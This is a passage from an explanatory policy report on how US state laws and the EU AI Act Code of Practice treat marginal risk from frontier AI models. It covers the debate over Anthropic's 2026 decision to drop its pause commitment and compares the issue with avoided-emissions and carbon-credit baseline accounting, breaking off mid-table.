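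The New York act also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. After an incident, a company might use this provision to argue that a rival's model would have served the attacker equally well. But the provision concerns responsibility for harm and does not change what the company has to assess beforehand.

The other provision lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services adopt regulations and consider further reporting requirements. The office could probably require developers to name their baselines without another law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill that Senator Gounardes introduced in May 2026, would require the office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The word "levels"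 suggests a limit on total risk rather than on each increase, but the bill contains no number and does not specify whose total it means.

California and New York each allow a developer to follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting safety incidents instead of the state's. Neither state allows this for risk assessments, so a federal baseline would apply alongside the state definitions unless Congress overrode them.

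### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk", meaning risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

The AI Act's definition compares a model with other models, but its effect is the opposite of a competitor baseline's. A model that only equals its best rivals meets the Act's definition, but it might fall outside Meta's "critical" threshold because it would not be uniquely dangerous.

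The difficulty arises as the best models improve. Suppose only the leading models of 2026 can give novices a certain kind of dangerous help, and a hundred cheaper models can by 2028. The total danger would probably have grown, but a company could argue that the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced capabilities.

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily use to comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to consider four risks for every model it covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory cannot exclude any of these four on the grounds that weaker models also pose it. But the independent experts who led the drafting expected the obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They asked the European Commission to interpret the obligations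 as covering only risks specific to the frontier, partly because the act's computing threshold might soon capture hundreds of models.

The Code's descriptions of the four risks roughly follow the division that Koessler and colleagues recommend. For weapons and cyberattacks, the Code refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" or significantly increasing the potential impact, both of which are comparisons. For loss of control, it refers to humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, with no comparison.

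However, the Code does not specify the baseline for measuring how much a model lowers the barriers. If a novice would need twelve months to prepare an attack without AI, four with existing models and three with a new one, the new model lowers the barrier by nine months compared with no AI, or by one month compared with existing models. A company could call the nine-month reduction significant and the one-month reduction insignificant.

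### What the Code requires before a release

Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They can give the estimate in percentages and euros, or in words, using either a single rating such as "moderate" or a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact". They then apply acceptance criteria that they write and justify themselves. These criteria normally consist of tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached.

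A signatory may go ahead only if it finds each risk, and the "overall systemic risk", acceptable with a safety margin. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risks again. Formally, this is a limit on absolute risk, although each company sets the limit itself.

"Overall" appears to mean all the risks from one model, including its different versions. It does not clearly cover all of a developer's models, let alone the whole industry's. A developer with twelve models, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, could accept all twelve under a limit of 0.5% per model, although their combined risk is about 1.2%.

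The Code requires one explicit comparison of risks. In its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a signatory must compare the model's risks when its capabilities are fully drawn out with its risks when safeguards are in place. This shows how much the signatory relies on its safeguards, but not how much risk the model adds to the world.

### Models judged similarly safe or safer

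The Code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Its developer can skip independent outside evaluations, for example, and does not have to publish a summary of its report. The developer must show that

- it foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk
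- no known difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards would materially raise the risk.

The reference model must either have gone through the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. A model that qualifies by date does not need an assessment under the Code, but the developer must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. For models no more capable than those of mid-2025, the rule therefore works like an existing-models baseline with a fixed date.

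The developer also needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model. The Code presumes that a developer has this for its own models and for any other model if it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A rival's closed model would rarely qualify. A company therefore cannot rely on press releases to decide that a rival's model is equally dangerous, which removes much of the guesswork that Williams and colleagues criticise in competitor comparisons.

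Allowing minor increases could still let risk build up if each new model became the reference for the next. The Code seems to limit this by allowing a model released after July 2025 to be a reference only if it has completed the full assessment. A model that relied on the reduced duties may not have done so. If the original reference scores 60 on a test and its successors score 61, 62 and 63, the developer would have to compare the last model with the original and justify a rise of three points rather than one. If the original loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

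### Comparisons with rivals for security and safety

Commitment 6 of the Code, which covers protection against theft and unauthorised access, uses existing models as a baseline more clearly than any other provision in these texts. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download, since there is little reason to steal a model when a more capable one is freely available.

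The exemption is narrower than Google DeepMind's provision on security because its baseline includes only models with downloadable weights. That baseline is also more stable, since nobody can take back published weights. A model must be inferior to the best open model to qualify, so one that equals it is not exempt.

The Code does not specify how to compare models with different strengths. A closed model might be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at biology, perhaps because the open model's developer removed biological data from its training set. A thief would still have a reason to steal the closed model. One company's open release can also end the security duties for every less capable model.

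Williams and colleagues conclude that companies are apparently allowed to use open models as a baseline for security. They find it less clear whether companies may use competitors as a baseline for safety risks, which are the risks that filters, refusals and similar measures address.

The Code's text gives some support to both answers. Safeguards have to be "appropriate", which the Code defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company might argue that a stricter filter is not necessary if attackers can use a rival's model. The Code also lists market analyses of other models' capabilities among the information a signatory may gather.

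The stronger argument is that the drafters wrote an exemption for security but not for safety. They also set strict conditions for using another model as a safe reference, which would make little sense if a company could avoid them by citing any rival with weak filters. They use competitors mainly to raise standards, since they often expect signatories to adopt at least the "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the practices developers already accept.

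Official guidance does not appear to have settled the question since enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interpreted another part of the Code in detail, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the Office still has to enforce the rules using definitions that developers partly set for themselves. She proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal developers' choices of definition without dictating them.

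### Whether a developer could report marginal risk alone

None of the texts requires a numerical probability. They differ on whether a developer could comply by reporting only the risk its model adds to a baseline.

| Text | Baseline it implies | Would marginal risk alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | public sources other than foundation models, for information only | probably, if the report is not misleading |
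| SB 1047 (vetoed) | sources other than covered models, for information only | doubtful, because it barred the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk" |
| RAISE Act | same as SB 53 | probably, unless regulators add requirements |
| EU AI Act | less advanced models, for deciding which risks count | unclear |
| EU Code, safety | none named | probably not |
| EU Code, security | open models | no estimate needed if a more capable open model exists |

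SB 53 leaves room for marginal reporting because it requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments their own frameworks call for. If a framework calls only for a comparison with existing models, a summary of that comparison would seem to satisfy the law.

California and New York both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer with evidence could safely write that its model adds little risk beyond that of its rivals' models. Its statement would be harder to defend if it subtracted the risk from rivals' models and then wrote that its own model poses no catastrophic risk, because the legal definition of catastrophic risk does not include that subtraction. In New York, a misleading statement could cost a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each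 later one.

Both states also require a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework. If the framework names a no-AI baseline, a developer that switches to existing models as its baseline would probably have to explain the switch publicly. If the framework names no baseline, the developer could make the same switch without changing the framework.

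In the EU, reporting only a marginal figure would probably not satisfy the Code, which requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each risk and justify the overall result as acceptable. An increase of 0.1 percentage points could leave the risk at 0.2% or 5%. A signatory could still include the marginal comparison in its justification, and could choose the baseline. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies' biological risk evaluations are already hard to compare, partly because their baselines differ. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore both follow the Code but rate the same risk differently in their reports to the AI Office, one as "moderate" and the other as "low".

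## The argument that a small marginal risk justifies going ahead

Developers use marginal risk to defend their decisions as well as to describe their models. The defence usually runs like this:

1. If one developer stops, others will build comparably dangerous systems anyway.
2. Stopping alone would therefore remove little of the total risk.
3. A careful developer at the frontier makes AI safer through its research, its example and its influence on governments.
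4. The careful developer is therefore justified in going ahead.

Some people rely on the first two premises alone and argue that going ahead is acceptable because it makes almost no difference (the no-difference version). Adding the third premise leads to a much stronger claim, that the marginal risk is not just small but negative, because the world is safer if the developer goes ahead than if it stops (the net-benefit version).

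In the invented case, the developer's models account for 0.3 percentage points of the 1.2% yearly chance of catastrophe. If rivals would replace 0.25 of those points, stopping would lower the yearly chance by only 0.05 points. The no-difference version of the argument rests on that small reduction alone, but anyone making the net-benefit version must also show that the developer's place at the frontier prevents more than 0.05 points of risk elsewhere.

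### Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause commitment

Anthropic gave the best-known form of the argument in February 2026, when it stopped promising to pause if its safeguards fell short. It described "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, it argued, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

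In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic added that it had trouble persuading anyone else to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. A single company might also be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards, and Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

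Holden Karnofsky, who according to GovAI led the development of the new policy, has defended it at length. He helped design the first such policies in 2023 and says that voluntary pauses were never a main aim. He wants companies to set ambitious but achievable goals, because a company facing impossible requirements will be tempted to argue that its models have not triggered them. He also thinks that a lone pause in the current political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. He believes the leading company can most credibly propose that everybody slow down.

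Karnofsky thinks a pause could be right in future, and he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with a high-risk system if an industry-wide pause were a real alternative. But he opposes promising a pause in advance, because he doubts that anyone can specify the right conditions. His defence therefore supports keeping the option to go ahead, but it does not show that going ahead would be right in any particular case.

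Anthropic said in its policy that the situation it fears had not yet arisen, and it rated its own catastrophic risks "low" or "very low" in 2026. So far, it has mostly been preparing the marginal-risk argument for possible later use.

### Whether other hazardous fields accept the excuse

David Krueger, who founded the nonprofit Evitable, thinks that AI policy should never use marginal risk to excuse dangerous work. In a 2026 post, he imagines a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Its security is so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory then learns that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger thinks this discovery obviously doesn't excuse the first laboratory's work, and he sees no reason to treat AI developers differently.

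The example is persuasive but does not quite test the argument, because each laboratory's marginal risk is large. One careless laboratory has about an 11% chance of starting a pandemic in a year, and two have about a 21% chance between them, so closing one would lower the risk by about 10 percentage points. A closer comparison would be a laboratory whose scientists would move to the other one and do the same experiments there if theirs closed. The example does show that, to justify going ahead, a developer has to establish both that its rival is reckless and that the rival's risk would grow to replace its own if it stopped.

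Krueger also doubts that dividing a catastrophe among several companies makes any one company's part acceptable. Suppose ten developers together create a 10% chance of human extinction, and each would remove one percentage point by stopping. With about eight billion people alive, one point means 80 million expected deaths. The figure may be far smaller if the developers' risks overlap, but they overlap only because the other developers are also going ahead, and each of them can use the same defence.

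### What a set of decisions does together

The philosopher Derek Parfit discusses this kind of reasoning in a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) on mistakes in "moral mathematics". In one example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither shooter made any difference. Counting only the effects of each act separately implies that neither shooter harmed him, which is absurd.

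Parfit's solution is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes nothing worse by itself. The people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. If three developers' models are perfect substitutes, that group is all three. Each developer can correctly report a withdrawal marginal risk of zero, but that figure does not show that it did nothing wrong.

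This shows that the no-difference version is not a complete justification. But Parfit also describes a case that supports some developers' argument. One person gives a man a poison that will soon kill him painfully. A second person can save somebody else's life, but only in a way that will kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. The second person goes ahead because the man is already dying. Parfit thinks the second person acts rightly and the poisoner alone is responsible for the harm, because the man would have lived if the poisoner had acted differently.

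A developer could claim to be like the second person if it would really stop whenever its rivals did, and if its work protects people in the meantime. A developer that would have raced ahead anyway is more like one of the two shooters. Outsiders can't easily tell which kind a developer is, because that depends on what it would do if its rivals stopped.

### When someone worse would do the job

Another philosophical debate, about replaceability, concerns whether it matters that somebody else would do the same harm. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, a chemist who needs work and could take a job researching chemical and biological weapons, though he opposes their use. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Someone who judged only by consequences would tell George to accept. Williams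 objected that this ignores each person's special responsibility for what he does himself, as opposed to what others do. Mining companies have made a similar replaceability argument in court, saying that someone else would mine the coal if they did not.

People who give more weight to consequences can accept the reasoning in principle but question the facts. George helps by working more slowly than his replacement would, whereas Anthropic is trying to stay at the frontier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic can "reduce the overall risk from AI" by encouraging rivals to copy its safety practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says this works better for the company in the lead, but acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

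Amodei's evidence comes partly from recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one. This is reasonable evidence that rivals respond to Anthropic, but it does not show how much safer their models became.

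The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still influence safety standards from second place. For the third premise, the developer should therefore count only the safety benefits it would lose by giving up its position. Some safety research, for instance, might continue at a company a few months behind.

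### How rivals' reactions change the calculation

The first premise is a prediction about rivals, so testing it means estimating what they would do if the developer stopped. An estimate that removes the developer's models and keeps everything else the same leaves out the rivals' response. The following figures extend the invented case, in which the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1.2% while the developer continues.

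| If the developer stops and its rivals ... | Yearly chance | Change from 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| do nothing differently | 0.9% | −0.3 points |
| replace most of its models, adding 0.25 points | 1.15% | −0.05 points |
| do that and also lose the benefit of its safety work, adding another 0.15 | 1.3% | +0.1 points |
| feel less pressure and slow down, removing 0.2 points | 0.7% | −0.5 points |

Stopping could reduce the risk by half a point or increase it, depending on how other developers react. Withdrawal marginal risk is calculated with all the other developers' models held fixed, so it gives only the first row. A developer that reports a 0.3-point marginal risk may therefore be overstating or understating the effect of its decision.

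The premises are also in tension. If rivals watch Anthropic closely enough to copy its safety practices, they might take notice of a pause too. Amodei could reply that rivals imitate a company because they compete with it for staff and customers, and that a company loses both when it stops. That is plausible for a long halt but less convincing for a short delay by a company with a lead, because it could keep most of its staff and customers.

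Some evidence suggests that rivals would not simply race ahead. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies called for tools to slow development deliberately. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed their letter and OpenAI's head of safety signed it. In September, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI also echoed his later call for guardrails. Supporting a slowdown is much easier than slowing down, so none of this proves that rivals would follow. But it suggests that February's picture of competitors "blazing ahead" regardless is too simple.

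Karpf also points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors commercially. The claim that others will determine how fast AI develops is weakest when the leading company makes it, although a company can lead in sales without having the most capable model.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic soon provided a small test of what one company can do alone. On 30 November 2026, Amodei said the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision.

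The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the delay. Its median estimate is that dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. One reason the effect is so small is that the company postponed a training run but continued its other research.

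This appears to support the second premise. If dangerous capabilities brought a constant 1.2% yearly chance of catastrophe, delaying them by three days would avoid about 0.01 percentage points of risk. Any larger benefit would come from how Anthropic uses the six weeks. Better security or alignment could make the next model safer for as long as it is in use, and a forecast of when capabilities arrive does not measure that benefit.

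The estimate also concerns one kind of delay. Amodei announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expects that keeping such a rule throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposed as law, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That projection generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. These figures are highly uncertain, but they suggest that the form of a slowdown can matter more than its stated length.

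The first premise is also more credible for long halts than for short ones. A developer three months ahead of its rivals could stop for six weeks and still be in front, whereas a three-year halt would leave it far behind. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, longer than the American lead over China. But he concludes that governments need an international agreement, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to help get one. So people who agree that a long unilateral halt would fail can still disagree about whether to go ahead.

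### Making restraint conditional on rivals

Krueger's other main objection is that marginal reasoning works against cooperation. Developers should coordinate to avoid building systems with unacceptable risks. If each instead considers only how much risk it adds to the others', they can all go ahead while the total risk remains unacceptable.

Karnofsky replies that some companies close to the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He therefore thinks the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer a joint slowdown but fears that the others will cheat. If he is right, one company's restraint will not get those companies to slow down, and only regulation or other outside pressure will. His reply does not apply to companies that would slow down if they trusted one another.

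A natural solution for those companies is for each to promise to hold back if the others do. The appendix on competitors in Anthropic's policy contains promises of this kind for cases where the company has a clear lead, faces only careful competitors, or finds a better safeguard elsewhere. Karnofsky describes them as more a signal of the company's intentions than a robust solution to the coordination problem, and their conditions are hard to meet.

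Anthropic must match careful competitors, for example, only if it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model has contained the risk. Suppose there are four such competitors. Each has an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of being able to confirm those safeguards where they exist. If these chances are independent, Anthropic would have strong evidence about all four only about 17% of the time ((0.8 × 0.8)⁴).

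The same promise would not break a deadlock even if every company adopted it. It would require all five companies to stay careful if they already were, but if all five were careless, one would have to change first, and the promise would not oblige any of them to do so. Anthropic's commitment for when it has a clear lead could make it the first to change, but only around the time its models reach the automated research threshold.

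In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz notes that the commitments have a more basic gap. They do not cover the situation he considers most likely, in which Anthropic lacks a significant lead and a strong competitor has worse safeguards. He presumes that Anthropic would then go ahead as long as it thought its own safeguards were sufficiently better, although the policy leaves it free to pause.

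A conditional version of the argument can survive Parfit's objection. In this version, the developer says it is going ahead only because others are, names the conditions under which it would stop, and lets outsiders check its conduct and whether those conditions hold. Amodei's September plan goes partway toward this. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, which Amodei described as the key to verifying any agreement on pace. He wrote that coordination among companies would still need government support because some useful forms of it are legally difficult.

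### Candour, or an excuse for others

GovAI examined in detail how the February policy change affected rivals. It set out three choices for a company that could not meet its old requirements. The company could pause, though it believed it would lose influence by doing so. It could keep the requirements and use the exception for rivals, which would give it a reason to call its marginal risk small "even when it wasn't". Or it could drop the requirements, explain why, and publish more about its risks. GovAI preferred the third choice because it considered candour about limits better than a commitment the company would not keep.

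A company that has to stop if it finds a high risk has a strong motive not to find one, so removing that requirement makes an honest report easier to write. But it also makes the report much weaker, since the company can now describe an unacceptable risk and carry on. GovAI notes that a pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted governments to act, and it expects a worrying Risk Report to have less effect.

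The new policy also changes the default. Under both versions, Anthropic's strictest measures depend partly on what its rivals do, so the two could produce the same safeguards when everyone's conduct is known. When it isn't known, the old policy kept strict requirements in place until Anthropic had made a case for relaxing them, while the new policy leaves the stricter measures optional.

GovAI's main worry about other companies is that they will treat the change as permission to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything comparable to Anthropic's Risk Reports. Eleven of them had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, so the influence that Anthropic counts as a benefit of being at the frontier could also lead them to weaken theirs too. An estimate of the third premise has to include both effects.

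In early 2026, GovAI also argued that if collective action is the main obstacle, as Anthropic reasons, the company should be pressing harder for rules that bind everyone. By November, Amodei was proposing mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous training and releases. If such a law applied to every serious competitor, a developer could no longer defend going ahead by saying that others would not stop.

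## Avoided emissions and baselines in greenhouse gas accounting

The claim that a careful developer makes the world safer by staying at the frontier resembles companies' claims that their products prevent more emissions than they cause. Climate accountants keep these avoided-emissions claims separate from the record of what a company emits, and researchers have tested many of them against evidence.

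### Inventories and avoided emissions

An inventory counts the greenhouse gases a company is responsible for in a year. The GHG Protocol, which writes the most widely used standards for corporate emissions, divides an inventory into three scopes. Its *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* defines Scope 1 as emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy the company buys, and Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of its value chain, including its suppliers' factories and its customers' use of its products.

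To calculate avoided emissions, a company estimates emissions in a baseline without its product or project, then subtracts the emissions with it. GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update White Paper* (2026) calls this consequential accounting, because it estimates the consequences of an action, and calls inventory accounting attributional.

An inventory does not require an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, but it can be a poor guide to the effects of a company's decisions. For example, if a new law closes coal power stations, Scope 2 emissions may fall for every company on the grid, including those that did nothing to reduce them. Consequential accounting would not credit those companies with the reduction, but its results depend on a baseline that nobody can observe.

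### How a company's emissions can rise while it avoids others

*Many Companies Inaccurately Estimate the Climate Benefits of Their Products* (Russell and Akopian, 2019) describes a Japanese company that makes double glazing. The company calculated that each square metre avoids 217.46 kg of carbon dioxide over 30 years compared with single glazing. Making double glazing causes more emissions than making single glazing, but double glazing avoids more than that by reducing the energy needed to keep rooms comfortable.

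Suppose another manufacturer, whose windows perform equally well, switches from single to double glazing and its sales double. The other figures in this table are invented.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1 million m² of single glazing | 2 million m² of double glazing |
| Emissions from production | 20 kg per m² | 40 kg per m² |
| Inventory | 20,000 tonnes | 80,000 tonnes |
| Avoided emissions over 30 years | none | about 435,000 tonnes |

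The company's inventory has quadrupled, but if its customers would otherwise have bought single glazing, it can truthfully claim to have avoided more than five times as much as it emitted this year. The inventory tracks the company's emissions from year to year, while avoided emissions are calculated by comparing this year's windows with the ones customers would have bought instead. Most of the savings are in the customers' heating and cooling, which do not appear in the manufacturer's inventory because a window doesn't consume energy itself.

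The claim can be true even if total emissions have risen. If the windows went into new houses, emissions from housing may have risen, though by less than with single glazing. Every company in an economy could report large avoided emissions while the economy's total emissions grew.

The period matters here as it does for risk. *Guidance on Avoided Emissions* (2025), from the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), an association of companies, allows the manufacturer to report either all 435,000 tonnes in the year of sale or about 14,500 tonnes in each of the 30 years. The totals are the same, but under the second approach the first year's avoided emissions are less than a fifth of the inventory.

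### Rules for keeping the two accounts apart

The GHG Protocol's Corporate Standard requires companies to report reductions from projects separately from their inventories, and its Scope 3 Standard requires the same for avoided emissions. The window manufacturer therefore has to publish an inventory of 80,000 tonnes. It can't subtract the 435,000 tonnes of avoided emissions to report minus 355,000.

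The World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation that helped to found the GHG Protocol, examined how companies calculate avoided emissions. Its 2019 paper, *Estimating and Reporting the Comparative Emissions Impacts of Products*, proposes a "neutral framework" that covers increases in emissions as well as reductions. WRI's review of more than 300 companies showed why such a framework was needed. According to Russell and Akopian, all of the companies reported that their products avoided emissions, and none explicitly considered how its products might increase them.

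WRI recommends consequential methods for any public claim that may involve market effects. For instance, if switching from tin to cheaper plastic containers lowers the price of the food inside, people may buy more of it, which would cancel some of the emissions savings. Russell and Akopian add that a company adding up results across its portfolio should include every product, not just the ones it expects to look good.

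WBCSD is more encouraging about avoided emissions but also forbids subtracting them from a company's emissions inventory. A company can claim them only if it has credible climate targets, climate science supports the type of product, and the product demonstrably causes a significant reduction. The company must also publish its assumptions and the share of its revenue that comes from those products, and it may not use avoided emissions to call itself carbon neutral.

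The revenue rule partly addresses selective reporting. If a company's claim covers products that bring in 5% of its revenue, readers will know that the claim leaves out the other 95%. They still won't know whether those other products raise emissions, which WRI's approach would require the company to consider.

The GHG Protocol is revising its standards. The March 2026 white paper proposes up to four separate statements: the physical inventory, an inventory based on purchasing contracts, a statement of the effects of a company's actions, and indicators in other units, such as money spent. Avoided emissions would go in the statement of effects. An earlier draft, GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update White Paper Annex F* (2025), says this statement would need safeguards against double counting and "selective reporting of only positive impacts". The *Draft Comment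 Letter* (2026) from EFRAG, which advises the European Commission on company reporting, also asks for "robust safeguards" on avoided emissions.

In a July update, the GHG Protocol (2026) said it would consult on a draft of the new rules in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the final standard, jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, in late 2028. Until then, it advises companies that want to adopt the approach early to report the categories separately, "without netting". As of March, it had not decided whether the statement of effects would be compulsory.

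### Additionality and the choice of baseline

A reduction is additional if it would not have happened without the action that gets the credit. There are many ways to apply this but-for test, and the GHG Protocol white paper lists eight definitions of additionality. Some require emissions to be lower than they would have been without the project. Others require that the project would not have gone ahead without income from carbon credits, which are certificates that each represent one tonne of emissions reduced or removed.

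Suppose a wind farm displaces coal power and would have been profitable without selling credits. The wind farm has reduced emissions compared with a world without it. But the people who buy its credits have reduced nothing, because it would have existed without their money. The reduction is therefore additional if the action being assessed is building the wind farm, but not if it is buying the credits.

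The baseline for a product also depends on what customers would have done without it. Russell and Akopian advise companies to compare a product with the one it is most likely to replace. For example, a television manufacturer should not choose a model with outdated technology as its baseline, and an efficient tablet avoids no emissions if people use it alongside their desktop computers rather than in place of them.

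In the window example, suppose 80% of the customers would have bought equally good double glazing from a competitor. Only the other 20% have better windows because of this manufacturer, so its avoided emissions are about 87,000 tonnes, not 435,000. The manufacturer may prefer single glazing as the baseline because it wants to show a large benefit, while an AI developer may prefer its rivals' models as the baseline because it wants to show a small harm.

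### Double counting between companies

Companies' inventories overlap by design. The emissions from generating electricity for a refrigerator are Scope 1 for the power company, Scope 2 for a business that uses the refrigerator, and Scope 3 for both its manufacturer and the shop that sold it. If those emissions are 100 tonnes, the four companies together may report 400. The GHG Protocol accepts this because each company can do something different about the emissions, but it warns against adding up Scope 3 figures to find a region's total. Direct emissions can be added if each source appears in only one company's Scope 1.

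Avoided emissions overlap for a similar reason. In one of WBCSD's examples, a company makes batteries and electric cars. Its batteries avoid 600,000 tonnes in other manufacturers' cars and 200,000 in its own, while its cars avoid 1 million tonnes. The company may claim 1.6 million tonnes rather than 1.8 million, because the savings from the batteries in its own cars are already counted in the savings from those cars.

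That rule prevents double counting within one company, but the other car manufacturers might still claim the same 600,000 tonnes. WBCSD therefore suggests dividing the savings between companies by each component's measured contribution if possible, otherwise by something like its share of the cost, and failing that, equally. It concedes that every method except the first is arbitrary, and it makes the division optional.

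Contracts can also move emissions from one company's report to another's without reducing them. Suppose two companies each use half the power from a grid that emits 100 tonnes. One buys renewable energy certificates from an existing wind farm to cover all its electricity and reports zero emissions. The other must then report 100 tonnes instead of 50, or half the grid's emissions will go unreported. Even if it does, the purchase has not reduced emissions. The GHG Management Institute's *Market based approaches in multi statement GHG reporting* (2025) argues that there is no point in policing such claims if they are "just shuffling the allocation" of emissions between companies.

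The GHG Management Institute's *A reporting statement for corporate mitigation intervention impacts* (2026) proposes that companies report the effects of their actions in a separate statement alongside the physical inventory, on the grounds that no single metric can serve every purpose.

### Evidence that baselines are inflated

A forest project's income can depend heavily on its baseline. The developer predicts how much forest people would clear without the project, protects the forest, and sells credits for the difference between the predicted and actual losses. Suppose a forest would lose 100 hectares a year without the project, but the developer predicts a loss of 500. If the protected forest loses 80 hectares in a year, the developer can sell credits for saving 420 hectares, although the project saved only 20.

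West, Wunder and colleagues tested such predictions in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (*Science*, 2023). For each of 26 projects in six countries across Latin America, Africa and Asia, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of unprotected areas that had lost forest at a similar rate before the project began. They then compared later forest loss in the project with that in its control.

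Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had generally reduced it by much less than they claimed. Developers of the projects with enough information expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimated that only 5.4 million of these, about 6%, represented real reductions. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits from the projects to offset their emissions.

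Verra, the organisation that certified the projects, objected that synthetic controls miss local causes of deforestation, such as a new road near a project's forest but not near the comparison areas. In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard and colleagues (2023) argued that the study used unsuitable forest data, matched projects badly with their controls and made calculation errors that biased it against finding a benefit. Mitchard co-founded a company that maps forests for carbon projects, so he had a commercial interest in the market, but that doesn't make the criticisms wrong.

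The dispute shows that independent researchers also have to choose a baseline and can choose wrongly. But unlike project developers, they do not earn more by predicting more deforestation. In late 2023, Verra introduced a new method that takes much of the choice away from developers by setting their baselines from deforestation data for a whole region.

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues assessed forest and other carbon crediting projects in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (*Nature Communications*, 2024). They combined 14 studies covering 2,346 projects with credits for almost a billion tonnes of emissions, about a fifth of all credits issued. The studies either compared the projects with similar places or businesses that had no project, or used field experiments. Probst and colleagues estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented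 real reductions.

| Type of project | Share of credits representing real reductions |
|---|---|
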